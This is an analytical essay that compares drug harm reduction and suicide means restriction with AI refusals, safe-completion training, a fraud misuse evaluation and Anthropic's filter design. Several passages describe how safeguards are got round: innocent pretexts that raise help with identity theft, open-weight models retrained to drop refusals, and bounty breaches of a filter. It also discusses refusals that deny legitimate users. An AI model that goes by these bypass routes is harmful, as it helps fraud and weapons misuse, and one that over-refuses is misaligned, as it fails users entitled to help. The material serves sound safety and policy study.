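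Refusals, like supply restrictions generally, also deprive legitimate users. American states run monitoring programmes that let doctors see which opioids a patient has already received. Doleac and Mukherjee cite a 2015 study by Angela Kilby, who found that these programmes reduced overdose deaths but also legitimate pain treatment, with roughly equal gains and losses. Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for AI. A model that cannot discuss virology might be less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to students and to scientists fighting disease.

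Refusals are a form of supply restriction. Armendariz cites research showing that policies aimed only at supply are often ineffective, but there are exceptions. When heroin became scarce in Australia, its price rose sharply, and existing users took less of it for a long time afterwards. A chatbot's refusals might reduce fraud in a similar way if they made the alternatives expensive enough. That would depend on what else is available, as it did when the makers of a widely abused painkiller made the pills harder to crush. The results from Swiss consumption rooms cannot show whether refusals would have this effect.

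### Safer answers in place of flat refusals

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it changed how its models handle risky requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models were trained to judge the user's intent and then either answer in full or refuse. They illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. An earlier model, o3, answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, so someone planning misuse could get the details by making the request sound like engineering.

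The newer method, which OpenAI calls safe-completion, assesses the answer instead. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: full answers to harmless questions, general guidance without usable instructions when details could be dangerous, and refusals with a reason and an alternative when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

In the second stage, the model practises on risky requests and receives a score for each answer. One grader rates how safe the answer is (*s*) and another how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

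*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose full instructions for the fireworks score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that withholds the specifications but points the user to fire regulations and the manufacturer's data sheet might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as useful as it can without giving dangerous details. GPT-5 answered the fireworks question in much the same way.

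Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 requests from real ChatGPT conversations and had another AI model grade the answers. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model with the new training gave safer answers to requests that could be innocent or harmful, and did about as well as the other on plainly innocent and plainly malicious ones. GPT-5 also scored higher than o3, by 9 percentage points on the ambiguous requests and 10 on the malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other respects.

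The failures were also milder. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules broadly agreed with the automated grades. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 percent of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 87 percent of the old one's, and more often judged the new model's answers to be more helpful.

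The rise in helpfulness on malicious requests, more than a point on a four-point scale, is less impressive than it looks. The scale automatically gives a flat refusal the lowest mark, so a model can improve its score by adding a few sentences of safety advice. The tests also graded only the answers, so they cannot show whether anyone with bad intentions settled for the safer version.

Safe-completion resembles harm reduction in that the model stays in the conversation and offers a less dangerous substitute. But methadone works as a substitute because it relieves the craving for heroin, whereas a general overview of how thieves steal cars, which OpenAI's policy allows, leaves a determined thief with a reason to look for the missing details elsewhere. The model also refuses someone who states a harmful intention, such as a plan to blow up a building, even if it would otherwise answer their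 questions, while a syringe exchange serves people who openly say they are going to inject. Safe-completion is therefore mainly a more precise form of restriction, and it most clearly benefits users who mean no harm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly presents a technique that keeps the model's refusals but makes them more explanatory and constructive.

### Advice for people who will go ahead anyway

Questions about drugs are different, because the danger falls mainly on the person asking. In May 2025 Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, and asked whether the sedative Xanax would help with his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous but then suggested a dose. Nelson died hours later with both drugs and alcohol in his body, and his parents sued OpenAI the following year.

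A flat refusal would have been better than that answer. A good pharmacist would have done better than either by refusing to suggest a dose, explaining that the two drugs together can stop a person's breathing, and telling Nelson that the nausea might be a warning sign and that he should call a poison centre at once.

American courts have required pharmacists to act on what they know about a customer, and advocates of harm reduction want to extend the same duties to chatbots. In 2002 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy had to warn a customer whose allergy to a prescribed drug was in its computer records. A 1994 Indiana ruling requires pharmacists to stop refilling a dangerous prescription when the customer comes back unreasonably fast. A chatbot under similar duties would use what the user has told it and notice when the questions become more alarming. It could explain how to test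 a drug for fentanyl, but not where to buy drugs or how to make them.

The proposal assumes that people a chatbot turns away will get worse advice from friends and internet forums. That is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it for the leading chatbots. A chatbot also cannot check that someone is an adult and not a beginner, as staff do at the door of a Swiss drug consumption room.

Two articles in medical journals extend harm reduction further into AI. In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) apply it to doctors and patients who consult chatbots. They argue that a ban would lead people to use chatbots in secret, so hospitals should provide approved tools and teach people to check the answers. In one of their hypothetical cases, a junior doctor accepts a chatbot's suggestion that a patient's chest pain is probably muscular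 or due to anxiety, and misses a heart attack. In another, a physician has a secure program draft a routine referral letter and then corrects it carefully.

*AI Governance* (2024) applies harm reduction to lawmaking, preferring workable improvements to ideals that nobody can put into practice. It argues that statutes cannot keep up with AI, so governments should begin with voluntary standards, which are quicker to revise, and give them legal force later. American regulators rely on a private body's accreditation standards for hospitals in much the same way. This proposal takes little from harm reduction beyond its pragmatism. Voluntary standards may influence companies that care about their reputations, but swindlers will ignore them. The doctors Moëll and Sand Aronsson discuss are careless at worst, so neither article offers much help against people who use AI to hurt others on purpose.

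### Limiting the damage after misuse

Protecting the people whom deliberate misuse would hurt is the better counterpart to harm reduction. This is part of what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation, which means accepting that the technology exists and reducing the damage that follows. They compare adaptation to the part of climate policy that prepares for warming instead of cutting emissions.

There are several reasons not to rely on safeguards alone. Some developers release models without any. A small team can often strip the safeguards from an open-weight model cheaply. Models also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. Defenses outside the model can still help in these cases. For example, a bank that blocks a suspicious transfer protects its customer whichever model wrote the scam email.

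Some of their adaptation measures fit the definition of harm reduction well because they limit the damage when misuse succeeds. If hackers bring down the power grid, a hospital with backup generators can keep treating patients. A company can keep false documents on its servers so that whatever spies steal is less useful to them. After a serious case of election manipulation, a government can investigate openly and, in an extreme case, hold the vote again. Other measures, such as criminal penalties, are not harm reduction because they aim to stop the behaviour itself.

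Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep making such changes. A society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. This can be slow: governments took decades to act against smoking after the dangers were widely understood. AI companies can help by releasing powerful models in stages, which gives everyone else time to prepare. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure resilience. Researchers first define the outcome they care about, such as how well a country copes with a predicted shock, then identify and measure the capacities likely to affect it.

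In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and called resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work once dangerous capabilities have spread.

This is a good argument for trying resilience measures, but it is not yet evidence that they work. Kapoor and colleagues set out a research agenda, and Bernardi and colleagues say they make no claim about the merits of their examples. Some of the measures, such as backup power, have long track records outside AI, but nobody has evidence comparable to the Swiss hospital data for resilience to AI as a whole.

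### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The main weakness of the analogy is that drug users mostly endanger themselves, while people who misuse AI mostly endanger others. Doleac and Mukherjee mention the view that people may do what they want to their own bodies, and observe that crime gives governments a clearer reason to intervene. Moëll and Sand Aronsson list respect and non-judgemental engagement among the core principles of harm reduction. A nurse can respect a heroin user's decision to inject, but nobody has a similar reason to respect a swindler's decision to defraud a pensioner who never agreed to take any risk.

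This doesn't rule the analogy out altogether, because drug use hurts other people too. Infections spread to partners, and some users steal to pay for drugs. Swiss cities opened consumption rooms partly to get injecting and the disorder around it off the streets. Hawk and colleagues note that practitioners have used harm reduction in work on domestic violence, where the victim is someone else.

A bigger obstacle is that people who misuse AI deliberately don't want harm reduction to work. A heroin user doesn't want to die, so he has a reason to use a consumption room or keep naloxone at home. A careless doctor doesn't want to harm patients either, and may welcome a safer way to use a chatbot. A swindler has no such reason to cooperate, because he profits from the victim's loss. He won't choose a chatbot that makes his emails less convincing, and he will look for ways around a bank's checks.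 Harm reduction for deliberate misuse therefore has to work through people who want it to succeed, such as pensioners, banks and hospitals.

Moral hazard also differs between drug use and misuse. If naloxone did make someone reckless, that person would bear most of the risk. Insurance that pays the ransom after a cyberattack helps the victim, but it also gives the attacker more money and a reason to strike again. A bank refund helps a defrauded pensioner but lets the swindler keep the money. Blocking the transfer protects the pensioner and keeps the money from the swindler, so it is the better remedy where the bank can act in time.

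Some kinds of misuse have no safer version. A clean needle makes injecting heroin safer, but a slightly less explicit fake nude of a classmate still humiliates her, so an image generator should refuse to make it.

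## When one route to harm is closed, do people take another?

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can give up, reword it or try another tool. The refusal achieves little if nearly everyone rewords the request or switches tools. Researchers have studied this kind of choice outside AI for about fifty years. Their best evidence comes from natural experiments in which a company or government closed one route to harm across a whole country without changing people's motives. The main cases concern suicide, opioid addiction and theft, and their results differed.

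### Household gas in Britain

In the 1950s British homes burned coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide and was the country's leading means of suicide. Over the next two decades the gas industry moved to cleaner sources, ending with natural gas, mainly because the new gas was cheaper. The switch is useful to researchers because its timing had nothing to do with how many people were suicidal.

*British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40 percent of the suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975. The total fell by 35 percent between those two years, though comparing other years gives a fall nearer 30 percent.

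In *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* (Kreitman, 1976), the psychiatrist Norman Kreitman showed that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. He concluded that neither a revision of the official cause-of-death codes nor a change in accidental deaths could explain the pattern, and he doubted that better psychiatric services or voluntary helplines could have produced it. But he found that suicides by other means had generally risen, in some groups markedly.

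Unemployment, which usually goes with more suicide, was also rising. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, call this combination the "British anomaly" and attribute it to the detoxification of domestic gas. When they excluded gas deaths, the expected link reappeared. Unemployment and suicide by other means had a correlation of +0.88 between 1955 and 1980, and +0.70 between 1964 and 1974, where +1 would be a perfect match. On their reading, whatever drives suicide when jobs are scarce was still present, but the removal of toxic gas had a larger effect.

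The correlations fit that reading but don't prove it, because any two figures that rise over the same years will correlate. If some people had switched from gas to other means, non-gas suicides would also have risen in the same years as unemployment. Kreitman and Platt thought the connection between unemployment and suicide was complex and probably largely indirect.

Estimates of how many people switched methods depend heavily on the starting year. Clarke and Mayhew's figures show that between 1963 and 1975, annual gas suicides fell by nearly 2,300 while suicides by other means rose by roughly 260, offsetting about a ninth of the fall. *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, Lester's review of his own research on suicide and homicide, uses a longer period. From 1958 to 1977, annual gas suicides fell from 2,637 to 8 and others rose from 2,661 to 3,936, offsetting almost half of the fall. Some of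 that rise would have happened anyway, because population and unemployment both grew. Over either period, far fewer people died by suicide. Harvard School of Public Health's *Means Reduction Saves Lives* cites an estimate of six to seven thousand lives saved over ten years. Suicide rates later began to climb again but did not return to their pre-1965 level.

### Scotland, the Netherlands and cleaner cars

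Other countries cleaned up their gas as well, with less consistent results. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons of all kinds in 26 countries. Their figures for household gas include these:

| Country | Suicides by household gas | Suicides by other means | All suicides |
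|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | −93% | +28% | −33% |
| Scotland | −90% | +57% | −10% |
| Netherlands | −97% | +66% | +31% |
| West Germany | −97% | +26% | +12% |
| Switzerland | −52% | −11% | −18% |
| United States | −86% | No clear change | +2% |

The first two columns compare the year before the change with about ten years after it. The last column covers slightly different years in some countries.

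Between 1962 and 1973, gas suicides in the Netherlands fell by 13.6 per million people while suicides by other means rose by 34.2, so switching could explain at most two-fifths of the rise. Clarke and Mayhew argued in a follow-up that suicide was already increasing in both the Netherlands and Scotland, which hid the benefit of the cleaner gas, but they could not rule out displacement. Lester and a colleague reanalysed both countries, using regression to separate overlapping influences, and found signs of switching in the Netherlands but none in Scotland.

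The gas also accounted for a smaller share of suicides in the Netherlands, about a fifth in 1962 compared with two-fifths in England and Wales, so even a perfect restriction could have prevented only a smaller proportion.

Within England and Wales, the response varied with age and sex. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) found that a rise in fatal overdoses partly offset the fall in gas deaths among women and younger men. Overdoses rose only slightly among older men, although doctors prescribed the more dangerous medicines to them more often than to younger men, so having a substitute in the house was evidently not enough to make people switch. Gunnell and colleagues conclude that the effect of closing off a method depends on how popular it was and on whether people have an alternative they find acceptable. Suicide by every other means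 also fell among older men, so something besides the gas was probably improving for them.

Cars provide a second test, because catalytic converters remove most of the carbon monoxide from exhaust. Converters became compulsory on new cars in England and Wales in 1993. By 1998 the rate of suicide by car exhaust had fallen 58 percent, and the rate by other means had risen 8 percent. Because other means were much more common, this rise offset about two-fifths of the fall. In Scotland, exhaust suicides fell by 73 percent in eleven years, but the overall suicide rate rose for a time and then returned to its original level.

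Household gas became safer in the United States in the 1950s, just as more families were buying cars. Lester reports that men may have switched from household gas to car exhaust, but women apparently did not.

Lim and colleagues suggest that cars gave weaker results than household gas because a rule for new cars leaves the old ones on the road, and catalytic converters wear out. A gas company changes the supply to every home within about ten years, and nobody can keep the old kind. In Australia, exhaust suicides rose by 36 percent in the ten years after the rule came in. Similarly, when only new cars in England needed steering locks, thieves stole older ones.

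Lim and colleagues tested, across 29 restrictions, whether deaths by other means rose more where deaths by the restricted method fell further. If everybody switched, the slope of the line relating the two would be −1. They found a slope of −0.06, which is close to no relation, and concluded that changes in deaths by other means were coincidental. The test does not fully support that conclusion, because deaths by the restricted method typically fell by only 1.18 per 100,000 people, while deaths by other means varied so much for unrelated reasons that a partial switch could easily go undetected. Only four of the 62 studies used a design that properly models the earlier trend.

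The most recent overview, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (2025), is more cautious. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues examined 20 reviews covering 179 studies and rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality. They accept that several restrictions work, but report some substitution after the changes to household gas and car exhaust. Studies in this literature rarely find either full replacement or no replacement.

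### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a painkiller that releases an opioid over twelve hours. People who misused it crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once, which was the most dangerous way to take it. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original pill and within days replaced it with one that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients could still take it as before. The new pill was a technical safeguard in almost the sense AI developers use the term.

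Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent over the next four years. Heroin deaths, which had barely changed for a decade, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

Both things happened in the same years as many other drug policies, so two teams of economists looked for ways to isolate the effect of the new pill. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states that had far more OxyContin misuse before 2010 with states that had less. If the new pill pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the high-misuse states. Before 2010, heroin deaths were nearly the same in both groups and followed the same trend, but afterwards they rose more in the high-misuse states. Each percentage-point drop in OxyContin misuse due to the new pill was associated with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Applied to the whole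 country, this estimate implies that the new pill caused as much as 80 percent of the increase in heroin deaths up to 2013.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used a statistical procedure to estimate the month in which each trend most probably changed. The result was August 2010 for prescriptions of oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin, and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the authorities track turned downwards at that point, as they should have if doctors had simply become more cautious.

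Evans and colleagues also grouped the states by how much oxycodone they had received and how many heroin deaths they had before the change. They took the earlier deaths as a sign of how easily people could buy heroin. Heroin deaths rose fastest in states where both figures were high, and the combined death rate from heroin and other opioids did not improve there. In the other three groups, the combined rate grew more slowly after the change, so the new pill may have saved lives in those states.

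Other explanations account for less of this. In 2010 and 2011, Florida closed many clinics that sold opioids freely, but Alpert and colleagues got similar results when they excluded Florida and when they controlled for state monitoring of prescriptions. They also found that misuse of OxyContin, but not of painkillers in general, predicted the growth in heroin deaths. A medical review by Compton and colleagues objected that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also see a slight rise in deaths from 2007, but it can't explain why deaths began rising so much faster in 2010. The price of heroin had also fallen over thirty years, from over $3,000 per pure gram to under $500. This made the switch possible, but such a slow decline doesn't explain a sudden change.

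The two teams agree that total overdose deaths did not fall. Evans and colleagues write in their summary that each prevented opioid death "was replaced with a heroin death", but they only failed to detect a fall in the national total, so there may have been a small one. Neither team could count people who never started on opioids because the pill had become less attractive, and any such benefit would take years to appear.

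The longer-term results were worse, however. In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2021), Powell and Pacula found that the states most exposed to the reformulation later had faster growth in fentanyl deaths and in overdoses overall. More people were by then buying from dealers, so they were exposed to fentanyl when dealers started selling it.

Only a small minority of people who took painkillers recreationally switched to heroin, but their deaths were enough to cancel the gain. Both teams cite a survey of people in treatment for opioid addiction, a third of whom said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs. Some 70 percent of those chose heroin, and only 3 percent of everyone surveyed had given up drugs. But among all Americans who took painkillers recreationally, less than 1 percent told a government survey that they had ever used heroin. People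 underreport heroin use, but the true share was still small.

Alpert told the American Economic Association that treating addiction might do more than disrupting the supply of a single drug.

### Thieves and the next street

Clarke, a criminologist, studied suicide to answer critics of his work on locks and lighting, who kept saying that a blocked thief would steal something else. He and Mayhew argued that if closing one route could prevent even suicide, it should prevent crime, "most of which seems less deeply motivated".

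The argument wrongly equates the strength of a motive with how long it lasts. A suicidal crisis can be desperate but over by the next day, whereas a burglar may feel nothing so intense but still need money next month. Lester's own tallies still give Clarke some support. In studies of access to guns, Lester found signs of switching in 12 of 19 analyses of suicide but in only 1 of 17 analyses of homicide, with 3 more uncertain. But limited access went with fewer gun homicides in only 9 of those 17, so there was often no drop in gun homicides for switching to offset.

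In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention measures such as locks, cameras and redesigned streets. The evaluators had checked 574 times for displacement, where crime shifts instead of stopping, for instance by counting burglaries in the streets next to a protected estate. They found displacement in 26 percent of cases, and in 27 percent they found the reverse, a fall in crime beyond the places or things that the measure protected, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to estimate the overall effect, displacement generally offset only part of the original reduction in crime.

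Diffusion happens largely because offenders don't know where the protection ends. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt showed this in 1998 by studying a radio tracker that American owners hid in their cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, so theft fell even for owners without one. A visible steering lock instead shifts theft to other cars, because thieves can see which ones are unprotected.

The review probably understates displacement. Evaluators tend to look for it where that is easy, in neighbouring streets and similar crimes. A count of local burglaries would miss a burglar who took up card fraud. The measures were also mostly small and local, and many of the offenders were young people who lived nearby, so the findings are a better guide to opportunistic offenders, who act only if it is easy, than to determined ones, who will spend time and money to find a way.

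Car immobilisers, electronic devices that stop an engine from starting without the right key, offer a larger test. The European Union made them compulsory on all new cars from 1998. In *The Engine Immobiliser* (2016), Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard compared Dutch thefts of the same models built in different years. This comparison addresses the main rival explanation, that crime was falling anyway, because a general fall would have reduced thefts of old and new cars alike. Some thieves switched to older cars without the device, but even after counting those thefts, they estimate that immobilisers cut car theft by some 40 to 50 percent.

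The shift to stealing older cars was also bound to fade, because owners scrapped more of them every year. Heroin differed in that its supply as a substitute was growing. Organised thieves later learned to defeat keyless entry systems, however, and car theft in England and Wales rose again from the mid-2010s, though it stayed far below its early-1990s peak.

### What makes people switch

A restriction is most likely to work when the motive passes quickly. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that suicidal crises are usually short and that people tend to prefer one particular means, so a delay may be enough. Addiction lasts longer, and an OxyContin user who couldn't get a dose one day wanted one at least as badly the next. The desire for profit also lasts, but unlike someone with an addiction, a thief who finds cars harder to steal can decide that the reward isn't worth the work.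 That may be why immobilisers worked better than the new OxyContin pill.

People also switch more readily when a close substitute is available, and what counts as close depends partly on personal preference. Lester asked people who were not suicidal to imagine choosing a means of suicide, and found that they differed in how acceptable they found the alternatives to their preferred one. Those who picked one means often rejected another that was just as available, but the reverse was not always true. Clarke and Lester listed "choice-structuring properties", the features a person weighs when choosing between methods, such as the skill and planning needed. For a thief, switching from a new car to an older one of the same make changes hardly any of these features, while switching to picking pockets changes nearly all of them.

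Physical distance matters too. Lim and colleagues cite research on safety barriers at places where people had taken their lives. Deaths fell by 86 percent at the protected places and rose by 44 percent at unprotected ones nearby, for a net fall of 28 percent.

How many people switch is only half of the calculation, because the substitute may do more harm or less. Call the average harm by the old route *h₁*, the average harm by the new one *h₂*, and the share of blocked people who switch *s*. The restriction reduces harm on balance if

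*s* × *h₂* < *h₁*

When both routes are equally harmful, the restriction helps unless everybody switches. If the new route is five times as harmful, the gain disappears if one person in five switches. This is roughly what went wrong with OxyContin. Switching can also work in a restriction's favour, since people who switch to something less dangerous are more likely to survive. The Harvard School of Public Health warns against restricting a method of low lethality if the likely substitute is more lethal.

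All three quantities can change over time. Some changes strengthen a restriction, as when old cars are scrapped. Others weaken it, because suppliers adapt as well as users. Alpert and colleagues report that when the American government restricted chemicals used to make methamphetamine, prices rose only briefly because makers switched to ingredients that were not yet regulated. No comparable group was trying to bring back coal gas. An evaluation that stops after a year will therefore overstate the effect of a restriction that has an organised opponent, and may understate the effect of one that is phased in as old cars are replaced.

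### What carries over to AI

The lesson about coverage applies most directly to AI. When one company's model refuses a request, other models remain available, as older cars did to thieves after England introduced steering locks. Those cars were eventually scrapped, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely. It may become obsolete for ordinary work and still be good enough to write a scam.

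People who misuse AI have motives as varied as those of the people in these studies. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate after a quarrel may lose interest within days, so a refusal could be enough to prevent it. The managers of a scam compound in Southeast Asia have a payroll to meet, so they will look for another tool and can pay someone to find it. The evidence on theft and opioids suggests that safeguards would stop many opportunistic misusers but few determined ones. Testing this directly would require studying what AI users do after they are blocked.

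People can switch chatbots more easily than OxyContin users could switch to heroin, and this is the least comfortable part of the comparison for developers. Those who turned to heroin had to find a dealer, risk arrest and take a drug that many had sworn they would never touch, yet some did it anyway. A chatbot user only has to open a new tab. Running an unguarded model on one's own computer takes more skill, which may put off a casual user, but it is painless and, for most purposes, legal.

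How dangerous the substitute is compared with the original route depends on the kind of misuse. A swindler who falls back on an old template sends a worse email, so *h₂* is lower than *h₁* and the refusal reduces harm somewhat even if every swindler switches. If he moves instead to a model with no safeguards, that model will also help him with the next steps, such as the fake website, and no company will be watching his account. The harm per swindler could go up. Before adding a refusal, a developer can estimate the substitute's danger by asking which tool blocked users would most likely try next and what else it would do for them.

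Diffusion of benefits, in which a safeguard also prevents harm it doesn't directly target, may occur in AI misuse too. If a company bans accounts for a pattern of behaviour without revealing exactly what triggered the ban, misusers are like thieves who can't tell which cars have trackers, and some may avoid requests that the company would not have caught. A visible refusal works more like a steering lock, because the user learns at once that a particular wording or service won't work and can try another.

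A restriction that interrupts one suicide attempt can save a life permanently, because someone who survives a suicidal crisis may never have another. AI misuse has no equivalent to this lasting effect. A swindler whose request fails loses a few seconds and can try a hundred more wordings the same afternoon, only one of which has to work.

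## How do refusals, filters and capability removal work, and how well?

Whether trying many wordings gets a request past a safeguard depends on the kind of safeguard and on the subject. Anthropic offered bounties to testers who could get weapons information past its newest filter, and in about 198,000 attempts they found one serious way through. When researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute asked chatbots for help with fraud, they got noticeably more help if they didn't mention a crime. The two tests used different models and scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but part of the difference comes from the subjects. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, while an email in which a chief executive requests a payment is dangerous only if an impostor wrote it.

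### Training a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text. At this stage it will continue a request for a scam script about as readily as a request for a recipe, because its training text contained both. Developers then train it further on sample refusals and on ratings of its answers. This makes a refusal the most likely continuation of requests similar to those in the examples, but it doesn't give the model a list of banned topics.

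Refusals are probabilistic, so a model can refuse a request one time and answer it the next. They also depend on how closely a request resembles those the model was trained to refuse, so it may answer a harmful request in unfamiliar words or refuse a harmless one in alarming words. OpenAI's safe-completion training reduces this second problem by scoring the answer instead of the user's apparent intent.

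Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, and many people have done so. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, was hosting more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

### Testing chatbots on fraud and cybercrime

The AI Security Institute's *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent picture of how well refusals work against ordinary crime. It covers romance scams, identity theft, and "CEO fraud", in which a swindler poses as an executive to get an employee to send money. Romance fraud alone costs people in the UK about £106 million a year.

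Mai and colleagues wrote whole conversations to test chatbots, whereas earlier tests mostly sent one request and recorded whether the chatbot refused. They divided each crime into six stages: planning, researching the target, faking an identity, making contact, avoiding detection and scaling up. Each stage had two questions, the second a request for more detail, for a total of 12 per conversation. Police and policy officials checked that the scenarios resembled real cases.

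Each crime came in three variants, for a lone offender without technical skills, a lone offender with them, and an organised group. Each variant had two versions, one that stated the criminal purpose openly and one that asked for the same information under an innocent pretext. The researchers put these conversations to 14 models in various configurations, making 20,088 question-and-answer tests, and ran each test five times.

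Another AI model, GPT-4.1, graded every answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. Actionability measured how close the answer came to material that a criminal could use immediately. Information access measured whether it gave more information than a web search would.

| Score | Actionability | Share of answers | Information access | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic remarks | 88.5% | Refusal or basic search results | 67.5% |
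| 3 | A draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready to use, or better | 5.6% | Detailed guidance, or better | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave criminals little help. Their conclusion is fair for ready-made material, but almost a third of the answers organised information better than a person searching by hand, which could greatly help a beginner. The percentages also depend on the mix of questions. In half of the conversations the user announced a crime, which few real swindlers would do. With the innocent pretext, scores rose by an average of 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information.

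The pretext made the most difference for identity theft, which involved the most technical questions. When the purpose was openly criminal, the models refused almost everything, and actionability averaged 1.17. With the pretext, it averaged 1.89, and the information score rose from 1.25 to 2.39. The gaps were smaller for CEO fraud and romance scams, partly because the models helped slightly more with those even when the user admitted to planning a crime.

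The choice of model affected actionability even more than the pretext did. Two of the 14 were open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards. They produced ready-to-use material in 22.5 percent of their answers, compared with 5.6 percent for all the models together. With the innocent pretext, one of them, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a good laptop, had a predicted actionability score of 3.26, compared with 1.45 for Anthropic's much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's safeguards evidently account for some of the difference.

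The study didn't test the same model with and without safeguards, so its results don't show exactly how much difference the safeguards made. For the commercial models, the results also don't separate the effect of trained refusals from that of any filters the provider was running. The safeguards made much less difference to information than to ready-made material. Mistral Medium, an ordinary commercial model, had the highest predicted score for information, ahead of both altered models.

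The supposed offender's skill level hardly affected the answers. Stock tricks for disabling safeguards had no measurable effect, although Mai and colleagues expect more sophisticated ones to work better. Models that reasoned at length before answering tended to help more. One refused a question about gathering intelligence discreetly because the conversation's progression "strongly indicates malicious intent", but in another run it answered the same question with a note that the information had good and bad uses.

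Some of the grades are uncertain. On actionability, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts less closely (0.72) than the experts agreed with one another (0.85), where 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody carried out the same tasks with a search engine, so the comparison with web search rests on expert judgement. The study covers only text, while much reported AI fraud uses fake pictures or video. The models it tested date from 2024 and 2025.

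The study also included no honest users, so it doesn't measure how much legitimate work the refusals prevented. Someone who trains office staff to spot fraud might send exactly the questions in the innocent version, and a useful reply would count as a failure in the study.

### How a filter catches dangerous answers

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's was a set of filters called constitutional classifiers. Its engineers build one in four steps:

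1. They write a "constitution", a document that describes which content the filter should block and which it should allow. This one covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
2. A language model uses the document to generate a large number of example conversations of both kinds.
3. The engineers train a second, usually smaller, model on the examples, so that it gives any new text a score for how likely it is to be harmful.
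4. They choose a threshold, and the service blocks whatever scores above it.

Lowering a filter's threshold blocks more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that when Anthropic tried the first version of its filter on 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The filter also increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23 percent, which is a lot for a service with millions of users.

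The next version had to use less compute and be harder to fool. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first version checked the question and the answer separately, so it could miss an exchange that was harmful only as a whole. They replaced it with a classifier that reads the question and the answer together as the model writes the answer. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they added a test that runs before it and needs very little compute.

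The cheap test, called a linear probe, uses numbers that the chatbot computes anyway while it writes. These activations, as researchers call them, partly encode what the text is about. For each new word or fragment of a word, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight it learned from the examples, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

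Here *ψ* stands for the activations, *W* for the weights and *b* for a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores over a stretch of text, so one alarming word doesn't trigger it. If the average is high enough, the exchange goes to the larger classifier, and the final score combines both, with 55 percent of the weight on the probe. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the larger classifier, which didn't have to run on the rest.

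Anthropic tested each design by inviting people to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. In the table below, a serious breach is a single method that got more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | Serious breaches | Share of real queries blocked | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
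| Question and answer checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
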